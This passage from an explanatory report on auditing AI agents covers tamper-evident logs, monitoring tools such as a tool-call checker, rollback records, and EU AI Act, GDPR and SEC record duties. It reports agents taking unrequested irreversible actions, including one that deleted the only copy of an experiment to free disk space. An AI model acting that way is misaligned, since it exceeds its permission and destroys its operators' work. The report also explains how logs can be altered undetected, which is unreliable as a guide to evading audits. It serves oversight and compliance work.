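- **Detection.** A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security flaws, though, and a project can have many of them and still keep good logs.
- **Enforcement.** Aegis, a monitor that checks tool calls before they run, blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including the signing and chaining of its records. The attack set is small, but the delay is convincing evidence that good records are cheap to make.
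- **Recovery.** Another tool hides statistical marks in the agents' choice of words, so that someone with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents and no logs, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a separate test with all agent identifiers removed, it managed only 21–24%, against at most 4% for the alternatives. The operator has to add the marks while the agents write, so this is no help to a shop that made no preparations.

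All three tools come from the same research group, and nobody has yet used the framework for a complete audit of a deployed system. For now it is most useful as a checklist. Nian and colleagues turn it into an "Auditability Card" with one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. A company could reasonably ask a vendor these questions before buying an agent.

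### A hash chain over three records

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, while a change to a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it:

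link in record *n* = hash(record *n* − 1)

Here are three records from the refund run. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters, whereas the common SHA-256 function gives 64.

| Record | Content | Link to previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up order 4417: $40, no refund so far | None | 8c1f |
| 2 | Refunded $40 on order 4417 | 8c1f | 27ae |
| 3 | Marked order 4417 as refunded | 27ae | b350 |

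Suppose an employee later changes the amount in record 2 to $400 to cover up a theft of $360. An auditor would find the change like this:

1. The auditor computes the hash of record 1 and gets 8c1f, which matches the link in record 2.
2. The auditor computes the hash of record 2. Because the amount is different, the result is now e94d.
3. The link in record 3 is still 27ae. The two values differ, so somebody has changed record 2 or the link to it.

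The employee could repair the link by writing e94d into record 3. That changes the hash of record 3, so record 4 needs the same repair, and so on to the end of the log. In *Agent Audit Trail*, which proposes a log format, Sharif (2026) estimates that formatting and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that speed, an employee who can write to the log could rebuild a chain of 10,000 records in about a second.

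A hash chain therefore protects the log only if somebody else holds a recent hash. If the shop sent b350 to its auditor that evening, the rebuilt chain won't contain that value. An outside copy also exposes the simpler trick of deleting the last few records, which the chain alone wouldn't show because the remaining records still form a valid chain.

### Signatures, Merkle trees and outside timestamps

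A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The signer computes it from the record with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An employee without the private key can rebuild the links but not the signatures. A separate service should hold the private key, because a signature would show very little if the agent could use the key. Signatures don't protect the log from the key's owner, who can rewrite the records and sign them again.

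A Merkle tree lets an outsider check one record without reading the rest. The shop computes the hash of every record from that day, joins the hashes in pairs, and computes the hash of each pair. It repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Ten extra hashes are enough to show that a record is one of 1,000 under that root, and 20 are enough for a million. The shop could use this to prove to a bank that the refund on order 4417 was in the day's log, without handing over any other customer's complaint.

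An outside timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. The shop sends the root to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. After that, the shop can't pass off a rewritten log as the one that existed that day. Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so it makes sense to timestamp one root for many records. But with hourly timestamps, an employee has up to an hour to rewrite the newest records.

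Some systems combine these methods. Shah and Kathrotia describe one called the Agent Flight Recorder, which chains its events, groups them into Merkle trees and can publish the roots on a public ledger. On artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered events. It added about 48 microseconds per event.

None of these methods can prove that a record was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness logged everything. If a bug in the harness recorded a $400 payment as $40, the chain would preserve the mistake. A payment that the harness never logged would leave no gap, because the next record would link to the last one logged. Comparing the log with the payment service's statement, as recommended earlier, would expose both problems. The "unknown" entry that the harness writes before each payment also helps, because an auditor can follow up any entry that has no later result.

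### A proposed format at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards, and anyone can submit a draft to it. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted the draft *Agent Audit Trail* in March 2026 and revised it in August. The draft requires 12 fields in each record, including the agent's identity and version, the kind of action, its outcome and the link to the previous record.

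The August revision added a requirement for high-risk systems to write a record before, as well as after, any action that moves money or changes an outside system. A record written only afterwards can't prove that a check came first. The revision also recommends that a separate component write the records for agents with a verified identity, since an agent that logs its own actions could leave some out. An appendix suggests keeping two logs: a searchable one for the operator, and an append-only one controlled by a compliance team or an outside auditor. Comparing them hourly or daily would show whether somebody had altered either one.

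The format is weaker as evidence of what an agent did. To protect personal data, it excludes raw inputs and outputs and keeps only a hash of each tool call's parameters. An auditor with only the mandatory fields could confirm that a refund took place but not whether it was under $50. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the rule would be undecidable. The shop would have to store the parameters separately and securely for as long as it keeps the log.

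A plain hash also hides simple data badly. If the parameters are just an order number and an amount, anyone who knows the format can try likely combinations until one produces the same hash. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which also depend on a secret key, so someone without the key can't test guesses.

Deletion is another weak point. When a customer asks the shop to erase personal data, the format replaces the record with a marker that keeps the old hash, so the rest of the chain can still pass a check. An employee could use the same marker to remove an embarrassing record, so an auditor should ask to see the customer's request for each marker.

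*Agent Audit Trail* is a draft, not a standard. The IETF's page listed Sharif's March version as an individual draft with no responsible area director. The August version expires on February 19, 2027, and the IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as "work in progress". Competing proposals include *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), which covers agents that hand tasks to each other. In AGTP-LOG, another draft submitted to the IETF, the log's operator signs every entry so that an agent can't forge its own trail. A shop can borrow ideas from all of these, but it shouldn't yet tell customers that its logs meet an IETF standard for agents.

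### Recording a rollback

A rollback does not change the audit log, but the restore needs its own entry in that log. Without one, an auditor would see the agent look up one order and then start again on another for no visible reason.

Shah and Kathrotia would have this entry identify the restored copies of the environment, the conversation and the memory, along with the model server's cache and session. It should also list any external effects that had already happened. The shop should add who or what ordered the restore, and why. For the run in which the agent misread order 4417 as 4471, the log might look like this:

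| Entry | Attempt | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | The run starts on complaint 2093 |
| 2 | A | The agent looks up order 4471 |
| 3 | A | The agent requests a $40 refund on order 4471; the harness refuses because the names differ |
| 4 | A | The harness restores the checkpoint from before entry 2 and abandons attempt A; no payment or email has gone out |
| 5 | B | A new attempt starts from that checkpoint, with a note about order 4471 |
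| 6 | B | The agent looks up order 4417 |
| 7 | B | The harness allows a $40 refund on order 4417 under refund rule 3 |
| 8 | B | The payment service accepts the refund |

The agent returns to an earlier state at entry 4, but log entries are never removed. The separate identifiers let an auditor follow the successful attempt on its own and count the failed ones. That count can matter because an agent that gets a refund past the monitor on its fourth attempt deserves a closer look than one that succeeds on its first, even if the final attempts look identical.

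Sharif's format only partly supports this. It doesn't allow two records in one session to follow the same predecessor, and it requires parallel paths to use separate session identifiers. A shop could treat attempt B as a new session with its own chain and refer to that session in the restore entry. But the format's list of lifecycle events includes pausing, resuming and configuration changes but not restores, so the shop would have to add a restore event.

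### Checking old runs against new rules

Suppose the shop decides in December that its agents may email only addresses the customer has given, and wants to know whether any agent emailed any other address earlier in the year. Ordinary code can check this if the records have the right fields. Otherwise, a model has to reread every stored run, and do so again for each later rule.

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested a cheaper method:

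1. A writer model reads each stored run once, without knowing any of the rules. It writes a ledger, which is a factual account of the agent's actions with their recipients, amounts and results.
2. When a new rule arrives, a reader model receives the rule and the ledger but not the original run.
3. The reader returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

On long office tasks, checking one rule against a full run took about 30,100 tokens. The published figures imply that writing a ledger took about 31,900, after which each check took only 2,100. For *k* rules, the costs per run are therefore

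with a ledger: 31,900 + 2,100*k*

rereading the run: 30,100*k*

Checking with a ledger uses slightly more tokens than checking without one when there is only one rule, but fewer when there are two or more. For eight rules, it uses about a fifth as many. On shorter customer-service runs, which are more like the refund agent's, checking seven rules with a ledger took a little under half as many tokens.

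Accuracy here is the chance that a rule-breaking run gets a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test used 900 runs and eight groups of rules. The same small model did significantly better with ledgers than with full runs on four of the groups, and about equally well on the other four. For rules that combine several facts from an office task, it scored 0.777 with ledgers and 0.706 with full runs. A larger model that read the full runs scored 0.713.

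Most of that gain came from one rule, which banned emails to people the user hadn't mentioned. The gain almost disappeared when the small model had to list the relevant actions in the full run before judging it. The model then scored 0.772, compared with 0.780 for ledgers. The lasting advantage of ledgers is probably their lower cost.

Ledgers also leave things out. They did badly on long computer outputs and on rules about the content of messages, so the shop would still have to read the agent's emails to find promises of free replacements. When a rule required adding up amounts or counting orders in customer-service runs, the larger model did better with full runs than with ledgers. Plain code is a better choice for such rules if the amounts are in the records. Ledgers can also contain errors because a model writes them. An auditor can use ledgers to choose which runs to examine but should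 base any finding on the original records.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Once an auditor knows that a run went wrong, they need to find out where, and automatic methods are still poor at this. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, the source of the 14.2% figure mentioned earlier for finding the decisive step. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and the best result was 53.5%.

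Results on Who&When have since improved, but longer runs remain difficult. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. With the same recent model, five existing methods found the right step in 30–36% of the Who&When runs but only 3–13% of the LongRCA runs. A new method first picks out suspicious steps, then checks whether each one introduced the error or inherited it from an earlier instruction. It found the right step in 24.1% of the LongRCA runs and, with a stronger model, in 31.5% of a 200-run subset.

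One of these runs shows why the task is hard. An agent planning a trip mistook a room's nightly price for the price of the whole two-night stay. Later checks corrected an unrelated mistake in the budget but missed the wrong price. After several rounds of checking, the plan looked more trustworthy than it was.

People also find it hard to identify the step where an error began. When two annotators examined the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Some of the methods' apparent mistakes therefore reflect disagreement among people.

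Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found much the same with their own benchmark, TRAVERSE. They asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best result was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use, but 63.2% on scientific tasks, whose runs averaged ten steps. The models often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, found the exact step in 22% of the software runs and came within three steps in 49%. Newer models may do better. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, for this task, and it outperformed the much larger models.

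Judging whether a run had failed at all was easier for the models, but they erred in different directions. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but 39% of the runs it flagged had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failed runs. An auditor who relies on one model should first test whether it tends to miss failures or flag successful runs.

Auditors should also look at runs that succeeded. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their collection, none of which the tasks had required. Three quarters were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that counted as solved. In one such run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

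Better records could help trace faults as much as better models could. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, a program traced 98.3% of 120 planted faults to the right step with their full records, but at most 16.7% with ordinary logs. Removing the links between each piece of text and its source from the full records lowered the figure to 48.3%. The researchers planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to expose, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

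*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that derives checks for each step and logs every violation with the evidence for it. A model then uses this log to identify the critical step. On 170 failed runs, this method was on average 75% better than earlier methods at locating that step. Auditors can verify each logged violation without trusting the model's conclusion.

For now, an automatic diagnosis is best treated as a suggestion about where to start reading. Finding the step where the agent went wrong doesn't establish who is responsible. If the agent misread an order number and the shop had never compared the names, an auditor may reasonably hold the shop's managers responsible for the refund.

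### Why a rerun may not match the original

An auditor may want to confirm a diagnosis by running the agent again. One way is to replay the logged model replies and tool results through the same version of the harness. This shows how the harness handled them, but not what the model would have done with a different prompt, because the model isn't called during the replay.

A true rerun calls the model again, and the result may differ even if the log is accurate. Models usually generate text partly at random, and results can still vary with the randomness turned off. The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model. The shop's data will also have changed, so a lookup of order 4417 would now show a refund. A small difference in one reply can then change every later step.

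Reruns are still useful as a statistical test. The auditor can rerun the first step 20 times on its stored input, with the payment and email services disconnected. If the model misreads the order number in three of the reruns, the best estimate of the error rate is 15%, although anything from about 3% to 38% is plausible. If the model never misreads the number, the log could still be right, because a mistake the model makes 5% of the time has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 reruns.

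## What the EU AI Act requires of agent logs and oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep logs, assign people to oversight and report serious incidents, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants almost certainly is, although its operator has until December 2027 to comply.

### When an agent is high-risk

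The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considers them already covered by the Act's definition of an AI system, so the ordinary rules apply. In the FAQ where it sets out this view, the Commission calls its thinking on agents "preliminary".

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or its use may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) names recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement among them. Both tests depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so an agent isn't high-risk just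 because it works without supervision or moves money.

Annex III does not cover refunds for broken lamps, so the shop has no logging duty under the Act. It must still make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, because the transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026. If the shop later lets the same agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent will be assessing creditworthiness and will probably become high-risk, even if its tools and harness hardly change.

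Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* says it is hard to argue that an agent qualifies if it calls tools and acts on the results. It is even harder for a screening agent, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their work history is profiling.

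Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent marketed for almost any use counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Prohibiting its use in hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales page shows the agent ranking CVs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

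### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

The provider of a system has most of the duties. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* quotes the definition, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. One company can be both:

| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
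| An employer buys a finished screening agent | The vendor | The employer |
| An employer builds a screening agent on another company's model | The employer | The employer |
| An agency puts its own name on a vendor's screening agent and offers it to employers | The agency | The employers |
| An employer uses a general-purpose agent to rank applicants, although the vendor has clearly excluded hiring | The employer | The employer |

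In the second case, the model's developer has separate duties for the model, but the employer is responsible for the agent. The employer may need information that only the developer has, such as which version of the model produced a score. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the employer needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

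The last case is the most dangerous for an employer. An employer that changes the agent's purpose takes on a provider's duties for software that somebody else wrote. The original provider would normally have to hand over documentation, explain known failure modes and give technical access. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a ban must therefore meet the provider's duties with no right to the original provider's help.

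### The dates now in force

Many pages about agent logging, including Help Net Security's article and Sharif's IETF draft, give August 2, 2026 as the date when the high-risk rules start to apply. That was the original date. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the digital omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed most of these rules:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 |
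| Logging, oversight and robustness for Annex III systems, such as screening agents | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The omnibus postponed the duties but did not change the articles on logging, instructions, human oversight, robustness or log retention.

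The omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains the articles on monitoring after sale and on incident reports. Accordingly, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the incident-report requirement starts to apply. However, both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems doesn't apply to screening agents until December 2027. Nobody, therefore, probably has to report an incident with a screening agent before then, though the omnibus does not state this explicitly.

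Systems already in use get further relief. If a screening agent is on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. This relief may not last long for an agent, because developers often replace models and prompts, and it is unclear whether a new model counts as a significant change. The Commission plans guidelines on the closely related idea of a "substantial modification", according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. For systems meant for public authorities, the relief ends on August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

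Technical standards are late too. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the rules it covers. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed the European Commission's August 2025 deadline for these standards, and the omnibus cited the delay as a reason for postponing the rules in July 2026. Help Net Security named two relevant drafts in spring 2026, both unfinished: prEN 18229-1, on logging and human oversight, and ISO/IEC DIS 24970, on logging for AI systems. A buyer can check a vendor's claim that its logs meet a harmonised standard for the AI Act by asking for the standard's number and Official Journal reference.

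### What each article requires

The official text is available article by article, for example in the European Commission's *Article 12*. Applied to the screening agent, the main duties are:

| Article | Duty | Evidence from runtime controls | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Traces written by the harness | That the harness logged every relevant event |
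| 13 | The instructions explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs | A documented log format with version numbers | That the employer's staff can follow it |
| 14 | People can monitor, override and stop the system | Approval records and tests of the stop function | That reviewers notice bad decisions |
| 15 | The system is accurate, robust and secure | Restore drills and tests with planted faults | How it handles faults that nobody thought to plant |
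| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | The retention setting and a successful search for an old run | That the logs are complete and unaltered |
| 26 | The deployer monitors the system and suspends it if it presents a risk | Alarms, and a record of who responded | Harm that no monitor looks for |
| 72 | The provider monitors performance after sale | Error rates and reviews of sampled runs | Problems that deployers don't pass on |
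| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents | The trace, the saved state and the time when staff noticed | What caused the incident |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the times of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

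The provider of a screening agent has to choose which fields to log itself and, like the refund shop, can work back from the agent's rules. If the employer forbids the agent to consider age, nobody could check that rule from a log that contains only "applicant 118, score 41", even if it was recorded automatically. The log also needs the text the model received and any reasons it gave. Even these don't prove that age had no influence, so the provider should also test whether scores change when only the applicant's age does.

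**Instructions.** Article 13 requires the provider to explain the logs in the instructions it gives the employer with the agent. The provider can test its explanation by giving one of the employer's staff a rejected application and its log, and asking why the agent rejected the applicant. The instructions are inadequate if that person needs help from the provider's engineers to answer.

**Oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. They also need a stop button or similar control that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state".

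Stopping an agent in a safe state takes some planning. Suppose a recruiter stops the screening agent after it has rejected 60 of 200 applicants and emailed 30 of them. Those 30 people have a rejection that the recruiter may want to withdraw, and another 30 have been rejected without being told. If the harness holds all emails until the recruiter has reviewed the whole list, a stop at any point leaves nothing half done. The provider can demonstrate this by stopping test runs after each step and recording the resulting state.

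Recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a system should, where appropriate, have built-in operational constraints that it cannot override. A policy that the harness enforces fits this description, but an instruction in the model's context does not.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* points out that an organisational chart doesn't show this. Better evidence names the reviewer and shows what they may decide, what triggers their intervention and where they pass difficult cases. A record of approvals shows only that somebody clicked a button. Test applications with planted errors, like the refund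 shop's test refunds, would give stronger evidence of how well recruiters catch mistakes.

**Robustness.** Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. One way it gives to achieve this is technical redundancy, which may include backups or fail-safe plans. The restore drills and lost-reply tests from earlier sections are good evidence of this resilience. The omnibus adds that a system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This does not extend to the article's accuracy or robustness requirements.

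Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control, according to Article 26 and Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*. If the vendor hosts the screening agent, it may hold the traces while the employer holds the record of what recruiters did with the results. Neither could then reconstruct a decision alone, so the contract should give the employer access to the vendor's traces.

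Logs must be kept for at least six months, and the period also has to suit the system's purpose. If applicants can bring a discrimination claim a year after a rejection, six months is probably too short. IAPP notes that many mid-sized companies have a retention policy but can't show that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A simple test is to pick a random run from five months ago and have someone find and explain it.

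**Monitoring after sale.** Some problems appear only across many runs. If a screening agent scores older applicants slightly lower, each score may look reasonable, and only a comparison of hundreds will show the pattern. Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing such data. The Commission must publish guidance on this plan, with a template, by September 2, 2027, three months before screening agents have to comply.

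**Incident reports.** The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to harms including death, serious damage to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (quoted in European Commission, 2025). For a screening agent, the most likely of these harms is unlawful discrimination.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system is reasonably likely to be linked to it, and at most 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and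 the authorities.

This article also affects rollback, because until the provider has told the authorities, it must not alter the system as part of its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers could destroy evidence by restoring an old checkpoint over the faulty state, or by fixing the prompt and deleting the old version. The rollback procedure described earlier largely avoids this because it saves the current state first and leaves the audit log intact. The rule does not prevent the company from stopping the agent at once.

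The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies.

### Does the Act require tamper-proof logs or rollback?

The Act does not require tamper-proof logs. Article 12 contains nothing about hash chains, signatures or any other protection against later changes. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, output or performance. This might cover an attacker who edits the system's logs, but not an employer that edits its own logs.

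Article 12 doesn't use the term "tamper-proof", as Help Net Security's article acknowledges. Protecting logs from alteration is sensible even though the Act doesn't demand it, because an employer accused of discrimination has an obvious motive to edit its records. Logs can still have value as evidence if a company can't show that nobody has altered them, because an auditor can compare them with the vendor's copy and with the emails that applicants received. The article's author, who is building a tool for signing agent logs, goes too far in calling their value "zero" in that case. A perfectly signed log can also leave out the reasons for a rejection, so an outside signing key and chained receipts don't guarantee that a system satisfies the aim of Article 12, although the author expects them to.

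The Act does not require rollback either. Its closest provisions concern the ability to reverse an output, the halt in a safe state, and the backups that Article 15 mentions as an option. An employer can reverse a rejection without a checkpoint by having a recruiter put the applicant back on the list by hand. For an agent that changes many files or records, checkpoints may be the easiest way to meet these requirements. A vendor can fairly claim that its checkpoints help with compliance, but not that the Act requires them.

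### Are system logs enough?

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary logs are not enough, even when they contain every input, output, tool call and error. It argues that many serious failures come from how people and AI share the work, such as when nobody is sure who decides or a reviewer approves a result without checking it. The paper proposes that logs also record how the work was shared, including each handover of authority, the AI's intended and actual roles, the points where a person checked the work, attempts to repair misunderstandings, and who owned the final decision.

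Suppose the screening agent ranks 200 applicants and recommends rejecting 150. A recruiter approves the list after 40 seconds. The two kinds of record might look like this:

| Question | System log | Interaction trace |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Ranked 200 applicants and recommended 150 rejections | The same |
| What was its role? | Not recorded | Officially an adviser; in practice, nobody has changed its last 12 lists |
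| What did the recruiter check? | Approved the list at 10:14 | Opened 2 of the 150 applications before approving |
| Who made the decision? | Not recorded | The recruiter, under authority from the head of hiring |

In the system log, this looks like a human decision, but the interaction trace suggests that the agent made it. The difference matters to a rejected applicant and to the employer, which must provide competent oversight under Article 26.

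The paper illustrates its scheme with an invented hiring process and the case of Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. These examples show why the extra records could be useful, but not how much keeping them would cost or how often they would change an auditor's conclusion.

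The argument is weaker as a reading of Article 12. The Act requires a record of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that this requirement was not meant to apply everywhere. But Article 12 logs must also help the deployer monitor the system in use, and it is hard to monitor a hiring process without knowing whether anyone reads the applications. An employer would be wise to keep at least a short interaction trace as evidence of oversight, though an authority might well accept logs without one.

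*Article 14 at runtime*, a contributor's post on the Commission's discussion site Futurium, argues that companies are wrong to treat oversight as something they set up once, before deploying a model, because an agent can do harm with any tool call. It says the system should permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person, and record the reason and how certain the risk estimate was. The post represents its author's view, not the Commission's, and promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that keeps such records.

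The post's main example is an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless, but together they could amount to data theft. Detecting this requires rules that cover the whole run, like those in FORGE and VIGIL, as well as decisions on each action.

In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects that the first question should be why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Wehrung also warns that an oversight tool that outsiders can't inspect only moves the problem elsewhere, and that requiring approval for every action would make agents useless. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, replies that nobody can check the reasons for a permission without a record of how the agent used it, and that banks score every card payment but send only a few to a person for review. Both main points are sound, and a company can record its reasons for each permission as well as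 how the agent uses it.

Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves room for reviewing a batch of drafts instead of every action, so it doesn't conclusively support the post's argument. The article mainly governs how providers design a system, while Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. In the post's scenario, a deployer justifies its controls to a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products before sale. But among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently involve such bodies. The provider of a screening agent assesses its own compliance, so the first outsider to read the logs may be an authority responding to a complaint.

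### Long logs and the GDPR

A detailed log of a screening agent contains names, work histories and reasons for rejection, all of which are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR allows a company to keep such data only for a definite purpose and only for as long as that purpose requires. The omnibus confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations* tells deployers to keep logs for six months, "or longer if required by GDPR", but the GDPR mostly limits how long they can keep data.

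Suppose the agent rejects an applicant on March 1, 2028, and in April the applicant asks the employer to erase all their data. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that the law requires a company to keep. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise, so each law makes an exception for the other. The most sensible reading is that the minimum still applies, because the GDPR sets no shorter period for logs. Under that reading, the employer can keep the log until September 1, but should delete any copies it doesn't need to meet the minimum. After that date it needs another reason to keep the log, such as a pending discrimination claim.

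The employer can reduce the conflict by treating its records differently:

- **The decision record** contains an applicant number, the score, the reasons, the versions of the model and prompt, and the reviewer. The employer keeps it for at least six months, or until the deadline for legal claims if that is later.
- **The full text that the model received**, including the application, goes into an encrypted store that few people can open. It needs to last as long as the decision record if an auditor is to check the reasons.
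- **Copies in debugging tools** can go after a few days, once the complete log is safely stored.
- **Checkpoints** also contain applications, but they exist for recovery and are not event logs, so the six-month minimum probably doesn't apply to them. The employer can delete them as soon as it no longer expects to restore them.

An interaction trace adds personal data about the employer's own staff. A record that a recruiter opened 2 of 150 applications is useful evidence of poor oversight, but it is also surveillance of the recruiter. The employer should record whether the recruiter opened each application and whether they changed the decision, but not their scrolling or pauses.

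Checking for discrimination is also difficult because the employer may need to know the characteristics that the agent should ignore. The omnibus allows companies to process especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. This data therefore belongs in a separate test set rather than in the agent's ordinary logs.

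The refund shop's agent isn't high-risk, so the shop can't rely on the six-month minimum to justify keeping logs. It has to justify every log under the GDPR on other grounds, such as resolving refund disputes. Such disputes are a good reason to keep the amount, order number and authority for each payment, but a much weaker reason to keep every customer's complaint in full for years.

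## What financial, health and other rules ask of agent records and recovery

An agent that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules can still be subject to strict record-keeping law. Rules requiring brokers, hospitals and drug makers to keep records of orders, patients and trials predate agents, and most apply regardless of what produced the record. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, says in *GenAI* that its rules are "intended to be technologically neutral" and continue to apply when a firm uses generative AI.

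### Records of orders at US brokers

Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form the broker must keep them.

Rule 17a-3 (eCFR, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires a memorandum of every order, "whether executed or unexecuted". The memorandum must show the order's terms, any change or cancellation, the account, the times of receipt and entry, the price, and the employee responsible for the account. The rule also requires a blotter, a daily list of every purchase and sale.

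The rule was clearly written with people in mind. The memorandum must normally identify anyone else who entered the order on the customer's behalf, but it has no field for a model or a prompt version. A firm that uses an agent should record the responsible employee as usual and add the run's identifier, so that an examiner can find the trace from the order. If the agent chose what to buy under the firm's discretionary authority, the firm must also mark the order as discretionary.

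These are the minimum periods in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, which contains Rule 17a-4:

| Record | Keep for at least |
|---|---|
| Blotters and customers' account ledgers | 6 years |
| Order memoranda and trade confirmations | 3 years |
| Business communications, with any approvals | 3 years |
| Supervisory manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
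| Reports used to look for unusual account activity | 18 months |

For the first three rows, the records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

Until 2022, the SEC required brokers to store electronic records in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase. It then amended the rule to let them use an audit trail instead. Under this option, according to the SEC's guide to the amendments, the storage system must log every change and deletion with its time and, where applicable, the person who made it, and must keep enough information to re-create the original. A hash chain alone wouldn't be enough, because it can't restore the old text.

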